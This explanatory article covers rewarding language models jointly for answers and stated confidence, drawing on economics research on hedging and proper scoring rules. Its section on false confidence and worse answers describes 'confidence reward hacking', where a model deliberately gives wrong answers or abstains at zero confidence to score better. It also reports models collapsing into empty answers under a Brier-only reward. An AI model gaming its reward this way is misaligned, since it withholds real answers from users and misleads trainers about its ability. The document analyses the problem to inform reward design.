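# Hedging incentives when a model is rewarded for both its answer and its confidence

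## Rewarding an answer and a stated confidence together

Developers train large language models to answer questions partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward. People who rely on an answer also want to know how far to trust it, so some researchers ask the model to state the probability that its answer is correct, as a number between 0 and 1, and reward the accuracy of that number as well. A reward with both parts is called a joint reward. Experimental economists have long paid human subjects in a similar way, once for a decision and again for a stated belief, and have worried that the two payments interfere with each other.

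### A reward for correct answers only

Suppose someone asks a model in which year a certain bridge opened. Given the model's information, 1932 has a 60% chance of being correct, 1931 has a 25% chance, and other years share the remaining 15%. Any one answer is either right or wrong, so the 60% means that, over many questions on which the model's information is this good, its best answer would be right six times in ten. Below, p is this true chance and q is the confidence the model reports.

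The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek trained models on mathematics and coding problems this way, as Science News reported in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*. Under such a reward, answering 1932 earns 0.6 on average, while "Unknown", which most graders mark as wrong, earns nothing. The model therefore does better to answer, and would even if its best guess had only a 1% chance of being right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) calls guessing a dominant strategy under right-or-wrong marking and finds that the vast majority of popular tests use such marking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini attempted almost every question and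 got more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. The paper's proposed remedy includes a fixed credit for abstaining, which makes a guess worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above a matching threshold.

The stated confidence q does not appear in this reward. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.6 on average whether it reports 60% or 99%, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages overstatement. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, with the 0-or-1 reward and then asked it for its confidence. Almost all of the figures still fell between 0.9 and 1.

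### Scoring the confidence

The obvious fix is to penalise q for its distance from the outcome c, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. But the plain gap between q and c is a bad penalty, because a forecaster can sometimes lower the expected penalty by claiming certainty. In the bridge example, an honest report of 0.6 has an expected gap of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, whereas a report of 1 has an expected gap of only 0.40.

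Squaring the gap fixes this. The squared gap, (q − c)², is the Brier score, and lower is better. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for weather forecasts. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) describes how forecasters could improve their marks by "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier's original formula added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. The version here is half of that and runs from 0 to 1.

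A scoring rule is proper if the expected score is best when the forecaster reports the true probability, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the first clear statement of the idea to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines:

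Expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term of the second line depends on q, and it is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) proves the same result by setting a derivative to zero, but completing the square also shows the remaining term, p(1 − p), which is the penalty an honest forecaster cannot avoid. This penalty is 0.24 for the bridge, peaks at 0.25 when p is one half, and is zero when p is 0 or 1.

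The scoring rule should be strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that a rule that checks only whether q lies on the correct side of one half is proper but not strictly proper. With p at 0.6, such a rule would give reports of 0.6 and 0.99 the same score.

### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and it takes no account of q. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out correct: of all the answers to which a calibrated model attaches 80%, about 80% are right. The common measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten), take the gap between average confidence and share correct within each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers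 in it:

Expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

The model that Damani and colleagues trained on the 0-or-1 reward answered 63.0% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and had a calibration error of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer would have about the same error, because nearly all its answers would fall in the top confidence bin, where the gap between confidence and accuracy would be about 1 − 0.63 = 0.37.

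Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one occasion from another. Brier's paper lists ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. On the Brier score's original doubled scale, where lower is better, that constant forecast scores 0.42. The actual forecasts, which separated the wet occasions from the dry ones fairly well, score 0.19.

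However, a model can get a perfect Brier score without answering any question correctly. Suppose it answers "Unknown" to every question and reports a confidence of 0. The grader marks every answer wrong, so q and c are always 0. The Brier score and calibration error are then both 0, the best possible values, but accuracy is also 0. When Damani and colleagues continued training the model with 63.0% accuracy, using the Brier score as the only reward for content, it collapsed into giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. A confidence score alone is therefore unsuitable for training a model that is supposed to answer questions.

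### The joint reward

Put the two parts together and the reward for one answer is

R = λc − k(q − c)²

where λ is the fixed bonus for a correct answer and k is the weight on the confidence score. Damani and colleagues set both to 1 in their training method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With those values the bridge question pays as follows.

| Stated confidence q | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Expected reward when p = 0.6 |
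|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The last column is highest at the honest report. In the top row, a correct answer with confidence 0 earns nothing because the confidence penalty cancels the bonus.

When the report is honest, the expected reward depends only on p, and its formula is

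V(p) = λp − kp(1 − p)

This is the honest value of an answer. When λ and k are both 1, it simplifies to p², so 1932 is worth 0.36 and 1931 is worth about 0.06, which makes the more likely year the better choice. Doubling both λ and k doubles every reward but doesn't change the ranking of answers, so only the ratio of k to λ matters for a model that maximises expected reward.

### How training raises the reward

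The grader has no access to p, so training has to work from the outcome of each answer. A language model picks its words partly at random, so asking it the same question several times can produce different answers and different confidences. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by making outputs that earned more than some baseline more probable and outputs that earned less than it less probable. Over many thousands of questions, the average reward tends to rise. Older methods often train a second model to supply the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), instead draws a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the original work, and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then subtracts that average from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.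 The result is the answer's advantage, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains is a measure of how much better the answer did than the others in its group. Damani and colleagues use GRPO with 32 answers per question and leave out the division. They thought this might help the model learn from cases of extreme miscalibration.

Suppose 1932 is correct and the model has produced a group of four outputs: 1932 with confidence 0.6, 1932 with confidence 0.9, 1931 with confidence 0.9, and "Unknown" with confidence 0. With λ and k at 1, the rewards are 0.84, 0.99, −0.81 and 0, and their average is 0.255. Training therefore makes both 1932 outputs more likely and the other two less likely, and it discourages the confident error most. It also favours 0.9 over 0.6, even though the model's best answer is right on only six in ten similar questions. On the other four, 0.9 earns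 −0.81 and 0.6 earns −0.36, so training favours 0.6, and by a wider margin. If the model learns to state 0.6 at all, it does so from the balance of rewards across many questions that look alike to it.

### A false confidence and a worse answer

Waghmare and Ziegel treat two scoring rules as equivalent when they differ only by a positive multiplier and a term that depends on the outcome alone. The correctness bonus λc is such a term, so in the standard theory, adding it to a proper score does not change the q that a forecaster reports. This assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score and cannot influence the outcome, and either assumption can fail.

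A risk-averse forecaster may report a false confidence, giving up some expected reward to bring the good and bad results closer together. In the table, an honest report of 0.6 earns either 0.84 or −0.36, a spread of 1.20. A report of 0.4 narrows the spread to 0.80 and lowers the expected reward by only 0.04. A report of 0 removes the risk altogether but lowers the expected reward by 0.36. *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2008) describes the same temptation for people in economics experiments. Paying subjects for a decision gives them a stake in the event they are also forecasting, meaning any payment, apart from the forecast's own score, that depends on that event. Someone who has acted on an optimistic belief may then state a pessimistic one as insurance. The insurance can also affect the decision, because it makes a riskier choice safer. A forecaster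 who cares only about the average reward gains nothing from hedging and would lose 0.04 by reporting 0.4.

A model that has no dislike of risk can still gain from giving a worse answer, because it controls the event it forecasts. Unlike a meteorologist, who cannot hold off the rain, a language model writes the answer whose correctness it forecasts, and it can nearly always find one that is certain to be wrong. Under the Brier score, the unavoidable penalty p(1 − p) is zero for such an answer. With λ = 1 and k = 3, an honest attempt at the bridge question has an expected reward of 0.6 − 3 × 0.24 = −0.12, so the model does better by answering "Unknown" with confidence 0, which earns 0. With k = 1, the honest attempt is better, with an expected reward of 0.36. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, use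 the term "confidence reward hacking" for deliberate wrong answers, including abstentions wherever the grader counts them as wrong. The stated confidence is truthful in these cases, so a calibration measure alone would not reveal the problem.

In everyday speech, and in much discussion of chatbots, "hedging" means vague or cautious wording, such as "possibly" or "it may have been". Economists use the word more narrowly, to mean misreporting a belief or changing a decision so that one payment is high when the other is low, which lowers risk but also lowers expected payment. A model that writes "1932, though I'm only about 60% sure" sounds as if it is hedging, but it is not hedging in the economists' sense as long as 60% is the true chance that the answer is right. If the same model wrote "1932, confidence 0.4", that could well be a hedge. It could also be miscalibration, where the model judges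 its own answers poorly, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

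## Hedging by a risk-averse forecaster, in theory and in the laboratory

Blanco and colleagues open the 2010 version of their paper with a simple example of hedging. Two players each pick A or B without communicating, and each wins a prize x if the picks match. Each player also guesses the other's pick and wins another x if the guess is correct. A player who picks A and guesses A wins 2x if the other player picks A, and nothing otherwise. A player who picks A and guesses B always wins exactly x, because the picks match if the other player picks A and the guess is correct if the other player picks B.

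Let p be the chance that the other player picks A. If p is above one half, the sure prize is worth less on average than picking and guessing A (x against 2px), but a risk-averse player may prefer it anyway. Economists describe such a player with a utility function u, which rises more and more slowly as the payment grows, and assume that the player chooses whatever gives the highest average utility. If utility is the square root of the payment, the hedge is better when

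√x > p√(2x), that is, when p < 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

The prize cancels out, so a bigger prize would not change who hedges. A more risk-averse player hedges at higher values of p. With utility x^(1 − r), where r measures risk aversion, the threshold is 2^(r − 1). Experiments on risk commonly find r between 0.3 and 0.5, which puts the threshold between 0.62 and 0.71.

Hedging can also arise with only one player. Suppose a quiz contestant with square-root utility answers "1932" to the bridge question, with a 60% chance of being right. A right answer earns 1, and correctly calling the answer "right" or "wrong" earns another 1. Calling it "right" gives a 60% chance of earning 2, for an average utility of 0.6 × √2 ≈ 0.85. Calling it "wrong" guarantees earnings of 1, for a utility of 1. So the contestant gives the best available answer but calls it "wrong", despite thinking it is probably right. At a 75%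 chance of being right, calling it "right" has the higher average utility (0.75 × √2 ≈ 1.06), so the contestant reports honestly.

### The best report when confidence is a number

With a numerical confidence and a quadratic score, the hedge becomes a matter of degree. Take the joint reward with a constant k added, so that no payment is negative and the square root always exists:

Payment if right: R₁ = λ + k[1 − (1 − q)²]

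Payment if wrong: R₀ = k[1 − q²]

The constant makes no difference to someone who maximises the average payment. A risk-averse contestant chooses q to maximise p·u(R₁) + (1 − p)·u(R₀). Raising q slightly increases R₁ by 2k(1 − q) per unit and lowers R₀ by 2kq per unit. At the best report the gain and the loss in average utility balance:

p(1 − q)·u′(R₁) = (1 − p)q·u′(R₀)

Here u′ is marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of payment, and it falls as the payment grows. Rearranging gives

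q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × u′(R₁)/u′(R₀)

The stated odds equal the true odds multiplied by a ratio of marginal utilities. For a risk-neutral contestant, the ratio is 1, so the report is honest whatever the bonus. For a risk-averse contestant, the ratio is below 1 when being right pays more than being wrong, which makes the report too low, and above 1 when being wrong pays more, which makes the report too high.

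For square-root utility, the ratio is √(R₀/R₁). With p = 0.7 and k = 1, the best report is q ≈ 0.65 without a bonus for a correct answer and q ≈ 0.58 with λ = 1. The table gives the best reports for other values, again with k = 1.

| True chance p | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
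| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The λ = 0 column has no stake, so its errors come from the riskiness of the score itself. A report of 0.5 earns 0.75 whether the answer is right or wrong, and a risk-averse contestant gives up some average payment to move the report towards 0.5. The reported probability is therefore too high when the contestant's belief is below 0.5 and too low when it is above. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* recounts that Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy showed in 1970, for some specific utility functions, that risk-averse forecasters report probabilities close to uniform, while risk-seeking ones report very sharp probabilities.

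The bonus has a separate effect, which is to move the safe point. The gap between the two payments is

R₁ − R₀ = λ + k(2q − 1)

and it closes at q = (1 − λ/k)/2. That is one half without a bonus, one quarter when λ is half of k, and zero when λ equals k. The contestant is still reporting something between the true belief and the safe report, but the safe report is now lower. In the joint reward that Damani and colleagues used, λ and k are equal, so a risk-averse answerer would understate every confidence strictly between 0 and 1.

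At p = 0.7, risk aversion about the score alone lowers the report from 0.70 to 0.65, and the bonus lowers it further to 0.58. Only the second drop is hedging between the two payments. The distinction matters to an experimenter because a subject who reports 0.65 without a bonus is moving the forecast toward 0.5 for reasons unrelated to the other task. The two effects can also offset each other. At p = 0.3, a bonus of 0.5 moves the report from 0.35 to 0.29, which is closer to the true value of 0.3.

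Under the quadratic score, such misreports lower the expected payment only slightly. With k = 1, reporting q instead of p lowers it by (q − p)², so reporting 0.58 instead of 0.70 loses about 0.014 out of 1.49. The benefit of hedging is also small. For this contestant, the honest report is as good as a sure payment of about 1.40, and the hedged report is as good as about 1.42. In the right-or-wrong version at p = 0.6, the honest call is as good as a sure 0.72, while the hedge pays a sure 1. Someone who overlooks the hedge therefore loses much more in that version than under the quadratic score, where the loss is almost nothing.

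### When the hedge changes the decision

So far the contestant has given the best answer and misreported only the confidence, but the insurance can also change the decision. Suppose a contestant with square-root utility can either take a sure 0.4 or answer "1932", again with a 60% chance of winning 1. Without the insurance, the contestant takes the sure payment, because its utility is √0.4 ≈ 0.63 and the expected utility of answering is 0.6.

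Now add the second prize of 1 for saying correctly whether 1932 is right.

| Decision | Call on 1932 | Average payment | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 0.4 | "right" | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Take 0.4 | "wrong" | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Answer | "right" | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| Answer | "wrong" | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The best combination is to answer and say "wrong". The contestant would have taken the money if deciding whether to answer were the only task, and would have said "right" if making the call were the only task, so paying for both reverses both choices. An experimenter would be mistaken to read the decision to answer as a sign of confidence, or the call of "wrong" as a sign of doubt.

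The insurance can also run in the other direction, from the decision to the forecast. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, analyse a forecaster who reports a probability under a proper score and can also bet on the event. Each unit bet earns b if the event happens and is lost if it does not. At any bet between nothing and the maximum, the best choice satisfies

p·b·u′(R₁) = (1 − p)·u′(R₀)

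where R₁ and R₀ now include the bet. Dividing this by the earlier condition for the report leaves b/(1 − q) = 1/q, and therefore

q = 1/(1 + b)

As long as the forecaster can adjust the size of the bet, the report does not depend on the true chance. A stronger belief only makes the bet larger. With b = 3, square-root utility, and an endowment of half the maximum score available for betting, the forecaster reports exactly 25% for every true chance from about 21% to about 35%. Betting begins at about 21%, although the bet loses money on average until the true chance reaches 25%. The forecaster accepts this small loss because the bet pays if the event happens, which is when a low forecast scores badly.

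### Stakes that the questioner cannot see

The pattern in these calculations is not specific to the utility function they use. Armantier and Treich consider proper scores that pay the same for a report of one half whether or not the event happens. They prove that, under any such score, risk-averse forecasters move their reports towards one half, and that more risk-averse forecasters move them further. They also prove that, under any proper score, adding a bonus if the event happens lowers the forecaster's report. The proofs assume that the forecaster cannot influence the event.

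Multiplying the payments for accuracy has no such uniform effect. It makes the forecaster richer and so less averse to risk, but it also puts more money at risk. With the square root and similar utility functions, these effects cancel and the reports don't change. Higher payments make the reports worse if aversion to proportional risks grows with income, and better if it shrinks.

Experimenters often pay little for reported beliefs in the hope of limiting hedging. But small payments do not make reports honest if the forecaster has another stake in the event, a problem Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler identified in a 1988 article. The article reappears in a later collection as Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. If the forecaster has no other stake, which Kadane and Winkler called the no-stakes condition, the report under a scoring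 rule approaches the true belief as the payments for it shrink to zero.

The odds formula shows why. Suppose the contestant also has savings of w. As k shrinks, total wealth approaches w + λ after a right answer and w after a wrong one, so the ratio of marginal utilities approaches u′(w + λ)/u′(w), which is still below 1. With square-root utility, p = 0.7 and both w and λ equal to 1, the report is about 0.64 when k is 1 and about 0.62 when k is close to zero. Shrinking the payment reduces the gain from misreporting and the gain from truthful reporting in the same proportion.

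Savings matter more. If the contestant has savings of 100 and treats the quiz winnings as an addition to them, the report rounds to 0.70 whether k is 1 or close to zero. People will therefore hedge substantially over a few pounds or dollars only if they judge the winnings more or less as if they had no other money. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that a subject's wealth is almost always unobservable and use their utility function only as an illustration.

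Kadane and Winkler also examined methods other than scoring rules. One offers a choice between a prize if the event happens and the same prize with a known chance m, and looks for the m at which the person is indifferent. Without other stakes, this reveals the true belief however risk-averse the person is, because there are only two possible payments. With a bonus λ riding on the event and a prize of M, indifference instead requires

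m/(1 − m) = p/(1 − p) × [u(λ + M) − u(λ)]/[u(M) − u(0)]

With square-root utility and both λ and M equal to 1, the last factor is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, so a contestant with p = 0.7 states 0.49. The prize is worth less to someone who has already won the bonus, which makes a bet that pays only alongside the bonus less attractive. This case isolates the effect of the stake, because the pull towards one half is absent. Kadane and Winkler found that all the procedures they studied recover the true belief when utility is linear in money.

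A questioner who knows both the utility function and the stake can reverse the distortion by solving the odds formula for p. If the stake is unknown, the same report can reflect different beliefs. With square-root utility, a report of 0.58 could come from someone with p = 0.70 and a bonus of 1, or from someone with p = 0.61 and no bonus. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved a related impossibility theorem in 1995. As Armantier and Treich summarise it, no method that infers beliefs from the rate at which people trade money in one outcome for money in the other can be unbiased when the stakes are hidden. The theorem holds even if the experimenter knows the utility function and can run several experiments.

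*Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment Is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) later offered two ways around the problem. One assumes that utility is bounded above and below, and the other infers the hidden endowment from earlier choices before asking for the probability. Both need assumptions about the person that go well beyond a disclosed scoring rule.

The theorem is less of a problem for a joint reward than it sounds, because the designer sets λ and therefore knows it. The hidden stakes are the ones outside the reward formula. Blanco and colleagues borrow Karni's example of a surgeon who, when predicting the outcome of an operation, may care about reputation as well as accuracy.

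### Two games in the laboratory

Before 2010, there was little evidence on whether people actually hedge, and most of it was indirect. Blanco and colleagues knew of only three studies that had looked for hedging in stated beliefs. One compared the forecasts of traders in an experimental asset market with those of observers who earned money only for accurate forecasts, and found no significant difference in accuracy.

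Blanco and colleagues tested for hedging by running the same game under two payment schemes. Some subjects were paid for both their decision and their stated belief. The rest were paid for only one of the two, chosen at random, which in theory removes any reason to hedge. Blanco and colleagues doubled the exchange rate for this second group to keep the expected payment for each task the same. A difference between the groups would then be evidence of hedging, even without measuring each subject's risk aversion.

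Their first game was a sequential prisoner's dilemma, played at Royal Holloway, University of London, with 30 students under each scheme. The first mover can stop the game, which gives each player 10 units, or cooperate. If the first mover cooperates, the second mover can cooperate too, which gives each player 14, or defect, which gives the second mover 17 and the first mover 7. A selfish first mover who is indifferent to risk should cooperate if the chance that the second mover will cooperate is at least 3/7, or about 43%.

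Each session had ten students. They first decided what they would do as second mover, then guessed how many of the other nine had chosen to cooperate, and finally decided what to do as first mover. The guess earned up to 15 units under a quadratic score:

15 × [1 − ((true number − guess)/9)²]

Someone who cooperates as first mover loses money if the others defect, and can insure against that by guessing low. So if students hedged, paying them for both tasks should have led to more cooperation, lower guesses among the cooperators, or both.

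It produced neither. As first movers, 16 of the 30 students cooperated when both tasks paid, against 17 of 30 when only one did. The cooperators' mean guesses were 6.13 and 6.18 out of 9, and the defectors' were 2.64 and 2.69. Nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards, although 8 of the 30 students with both tasks paid said they had made their guess less extreme to reduce risk. That pull towards the middle does not depend on the other task. There was no hedging either in an additional treatment that presented the same incentives as a financial investment.

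The experiment was a weak test of hedging, although Blanco and colleagues took considerable comfort from its results in their 2008 working paper. Their calculations show that, at ordinary levels of risk aversion, hedging would change behaviour only for a narrow range of beliefs not far above 43%, and would lower the guess by only one person. The cooperators' average guess corresponds to about 68% and the defectors' to about 29%, so many students were probably well outside that range. The sample was also small. The published standard deviations imply a standard error of roughly 0.56 for the difference between the cooperators' means, so the experiment could easily have missed a shift of half a person. The results do show that there was no large-scale hedging in a fairly typical experiment of this kind.

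The 2010 version used a game designed to make the hedge as obvious as possible. Two students in Copenhagen each chose X or Y. They earned nothing if they chose the same letter. If their choices differed, the student with X earned 16 units and the student with Y earned 14. Each student also guessed the other's choice at one of five levels of certainty. The strongest guess paid 15 if correct and nothing if wrong, and the weakest paid 7 if correct and 4 if wrong.

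This payment is not a proper score, since it encourages risk-neutral people to claim maximum certainty. The experimenters chose it because it was easy to understand and made hedges easy to see. A student who plays X and guesses "strongly X" earns 15 or 16 whatever the other student does, while one who plays X and guesses "strongly Y" earns either 31 or nothing. For r between 0.3 and 0.5, the theory predicts hedging when a student thinks the chance that the other plays X is between about 45% and 60%, which is where most sensible beliefs about this game should lie.

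| | Both tasks paid | One task paid at random |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 40 | 74 |
| Chose a combination that matches a hedge | 13 (32.5%) | 12 (16.2%) |
| Explained the hedge in the questionnaire | 15 (37.5%) | 2 (2.7%) |
| Did both | 11 (27.5%) | 0 |

The right-hand column pools two versions of the instructions, one of which stressed that the two payments could not compensate for each other. The difference in choices is borderline significant, with a p-value of 0.058 on one standard test and 0.048 on a more powerful one. The questionnaires provide clearer evidence. Of the 13 students whose choices matched a hedge when both tasks paid, 11 explained the logic, while none of the 12 in the right-hand column did. Those 12 choices need an explanation other than ordinary hedging, such as confusion or guesswork. This suggests that a little over a quarter of the students hedged knowingly.

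Four students explained the hedge but did not use it. Some students who declined it said they preferred the chance of a higher payment. Others thought the hedge was so obvious that most people would play X, so they played Y and guessed "strongly X", hoping to win 29. The opportunity to hedge changed these students' choices even though they did not hedge. This indirect effect depends on having an opponent, so it would not arise for someone answering a factual question.

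In other versions of the game, the results depended heavily on presentation. When students guessed only X or Y, with no level of certainty, the two payment schemes produced almost the same choices, although some students again described the hedge clearly. Without the certainty levels, deliberate hedges and random choices look alike. When the experimenters added a guess with a safe payment, hedging almost disappeared. Many students took the safe guess even though the hedge was a better way to avoid risk, perhaps because they stopped looking once they found an easy way to be safe. A quadratic score also offers an easy safe option, since a report of one half earns the same for either outcome.

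Blanco and colleagues conclude that hedging is a problem mainly when the opportunity is prominent and the incentive strong. Their results fit the calculations above, in which hedging gains little under the quadratic score and a lot in the two-letter game. But the two experiments also differ in the game, the scoring rule and the location, so we cannot tell from them whether the strength of the incentive or the prominence of the opportunity mattered more.

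### Dice, bonuses and bets

Armantier and Treich varied the stake. In June 2009 they ran an experiment with 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where the exchange rate made substantial payments possible. Each subject considered 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with true chances from 3% to 90%. Because the experimenters knew these chances, they could compare each report with the right answer, which is impossible when subjects forecast each other's behaviour.

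Subjects picked a row from a table of 149 pairs of payments, one if the event happened and one if it didn't, without having to name a probability. The pairs came from a quadratic score with a maximum of 4,000 CFA francs (about nine dollars), so each row corresponded to a reported probability. At the end, a random draw selected one event for payment.

The control group had no stake in the event other than its forecast score. Two groups received a bonus of either 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened (λ = 0.5 or 2 when k is 1). Another two groups received 2,000 francs for each event and could bet any part of it on the event, with a winning bet paying double or four times the amount bet. The remaining groups either had scores ten times as large or filled in the enlarged table hypothetically for a flat fee.

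Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to each group's reports. One parameter sets the point where the report equals the true chance, and another sets the curve's slope at that point. The table gives the values of these curves for the simplest dice events.

| Group | Subjects | Report at 30% | Report at 70% | Report at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 43 | 35% | 65% | 84% |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs | 41 | 35% | 61% | 79% |
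| Bonus of 8,000 francs | 44 | 34% | 57% | 74% |
| Bet at double the money | 41 | 39% | 61% | 78% |
| Bet at four times the money | 41 | 35% | 57% | 73% |
| Score ten times as large | 43 | 44% | 57% | 67% |
| Hypothetical score | 48 | 32% | 68% | 88% |

At a true chance of 70%, the reports of the control group and the two bonus groups were close to the square-root calculation, which gives 65%, 61% and 54%. At 30%, the same calculation has the bonuses lowering the report from 35% to 29% and 21%, but they hardly changed it. In theory, the curve for the smaller bonus should also cross the line of honest reports at 25%, and the curve for the larger one should stay below that line throughout. The actual crossings were at about 42% and 39%. So people hedged against losing the bonus when they expected to receive it, but largely ignored it when they expected to miss it.

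The betting groups similarly bet more on likelier events and reported lower chances for those events than the control group did. Larger bets went with larger errors in the reported chances. This looks like the hedge in the theory, in which the score insures the bet. But the curves were only slightly flatter around the crossing point, without the completely flat stretch the theory predicts. On average, subjects also bet something on very unlikely events and held something back on very likely ones, which a forecaster following the formula would not do.

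The last two rows of the table are evidence against the common assumption that paying more for accuracy produces more accurate beliefs. Multiplying the score by ten, so that the maximum slightly exceeded a new graduate's average monthly salary, made the reports much flatter. When answers earned no money, reports were closest to the truth on average but noisier. Square-root utility cannot explain the effect of larger payments, because it predicts none, but an aversion to proportional risks can if that aversion grows with income.

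Some of the control group's error may have nothing to do with risk aversion. Armantier and Treich also included events that were just as likely as the simpler ones but whose chances were harder to work out, such as the sum of the two dice falling within a certain range. Subjects biased their reports more strongly towards the middle for these events, though expected utility theory predicts no difference. They may have disliked the uncertainty in their own calculations, or calculated badly. The comparison between groups is more reliable, because everyone faced the same dice and only the payments differed. It gives the best evidence here that a stake by itself lowers a stated probability, although the payments were well above those in most laboratory experiments.

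Later work suggests that not every biased belief is a hedge. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found biased beliefs in an auction experiment in which the true distribution was uniform. They ruled out payoff hedging, misunderstanding of the distribution, and a fault in the payment for beliefs as causes. Subjects' stated beliefs were correlated with their bids, which suggests that many believed what they reported.

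People forecasting their own success may also have a reason to overstate their confidence. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* examines experiments in which subjects choose between a prize that depends on their own performance and one that depends on a random draw. Many people like to be in control and prefer the bet on themselves even when its chances are somewhat worse, which inflates their stated chance of success. In that study, the stated chance was 18% higher than the true belief, and at least 68% of what would normally pass for overconfidence was deliberate overstatement. A monetary bonus for success gives a risk-averse person a reason to understate confidence, so the number reported by someone who also enjoys betting on their own ability reflects both motives.

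## Paying for one randomly chosen task, or in lottery chances

Hedging works because the subject is paid for both tasks, so a good result on one can make up for a bad result on the other. Experimenters can prevent this without knowing anyone's utility function by tossing a coin after the subject completes both tasks and paying for only one. Economists already used such draws in experiments with several lottery choices, and Blanco and colleagues proposed using them to prevent hedging.

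### Drawing the task that pays

The quiz contestant with square-root utility answers "1932" with a 60% chance of being right, then calls the answer "right" or "wrong". When both tasks paid 1, calling it "wrong" guaranteed earnings of 1. Now only one task, drawn at random, will pay, and its prize is 2 to keep the average payment the same. If the answer is drawn, the contestant has a 60% chance of winning with either call. If the call is drawn, "right" has a 60% chance of winning and "wrong" has a 40% chance. Across both draws, "right" gives a 60% chance of winning 2 and "wrong" gives a 50% chance. Neither call guarantees a payment, so even a very risk-averse contestant prefers "right".

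Paying for one randomly drawn task also restores the contestant's original decision. When both tasks paid, the contestant turned down a sure 0.4 and answered the question, because calling the answer "wrong" insured against a wrong answer. When only one task pays, the call earns nothing if the decision is drawn, so it no longer provides that insurance. The contestant therefore takes the 0.4 and says "right", as when facing each task alone.

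When confidence is a number, the average utility is

½[p·u(λ) + (1 − p)·u(0)] + ½[p·u(k(1 − (1 − q)²)) + (1 − p)·u(k(1 − q²))]

This leaves out the doubling of the payments, which doesn't change the choices under square-root utility. The bonus λ appears only in the first bracket and the confidence q only in the second, so the bonus no longer affects the best report. With p = 0.7 and both λ and k equal to 1, the best report rises from 0.58 back to 0.65.

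The reported confidence does not return to 0.70, because the score itself is risky and that risk pulls the report towards one half. In Blanco and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, 9 of the 30 students who knew that only one task would pay said they had made their guess less extreme to reduce risk, about as many as when both tasks paid.

Removing the hedge can make a report less accurate. At p = 0.3 with a bonus of 0.5, paying for one randomly chosen task raises the report from 0.29 to 0.35.

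Some experimenters have instead asked subjects to predict the choice of someone other than their own opponent. That weakens the link between the two payments, but subjects can still hedge if they think the other players are alike. Someone who believes that either everyone will pick A or everyone will pick B can play A against one person and guess that another will pick B. Paying for only one randomly chosen task prevents this hedge too.

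### Paying in chances of a prize

To remove the remaining distortion, an experimenter can fix the size of the prize and let accuracy change only the chance of winning it. A person's utility may rise more and more slowly with money, but expected utility rises in a straight line with the chance of a given prize. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf used this idea in bargaining experiments in 1979. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, turned it into a general way of paying for beliefs. For confidence in an answer, it works like this:

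1. The contestant states a confidence q.
2. The grader marks the answer, which determines the squared error (q − c)².
3. The experimenter draws a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
4. The contestant wins a fixed prize M if the squared error is below that number, and nothing otherwise.

A squared error of 0.09 is below the number in 91% of draws, so the chance of winning is 1 minus the squared error. Averaging over right and wrong answers gives

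Chance of winning = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Average utility = u(0) + [u(M) − u(0)] × chance of winning

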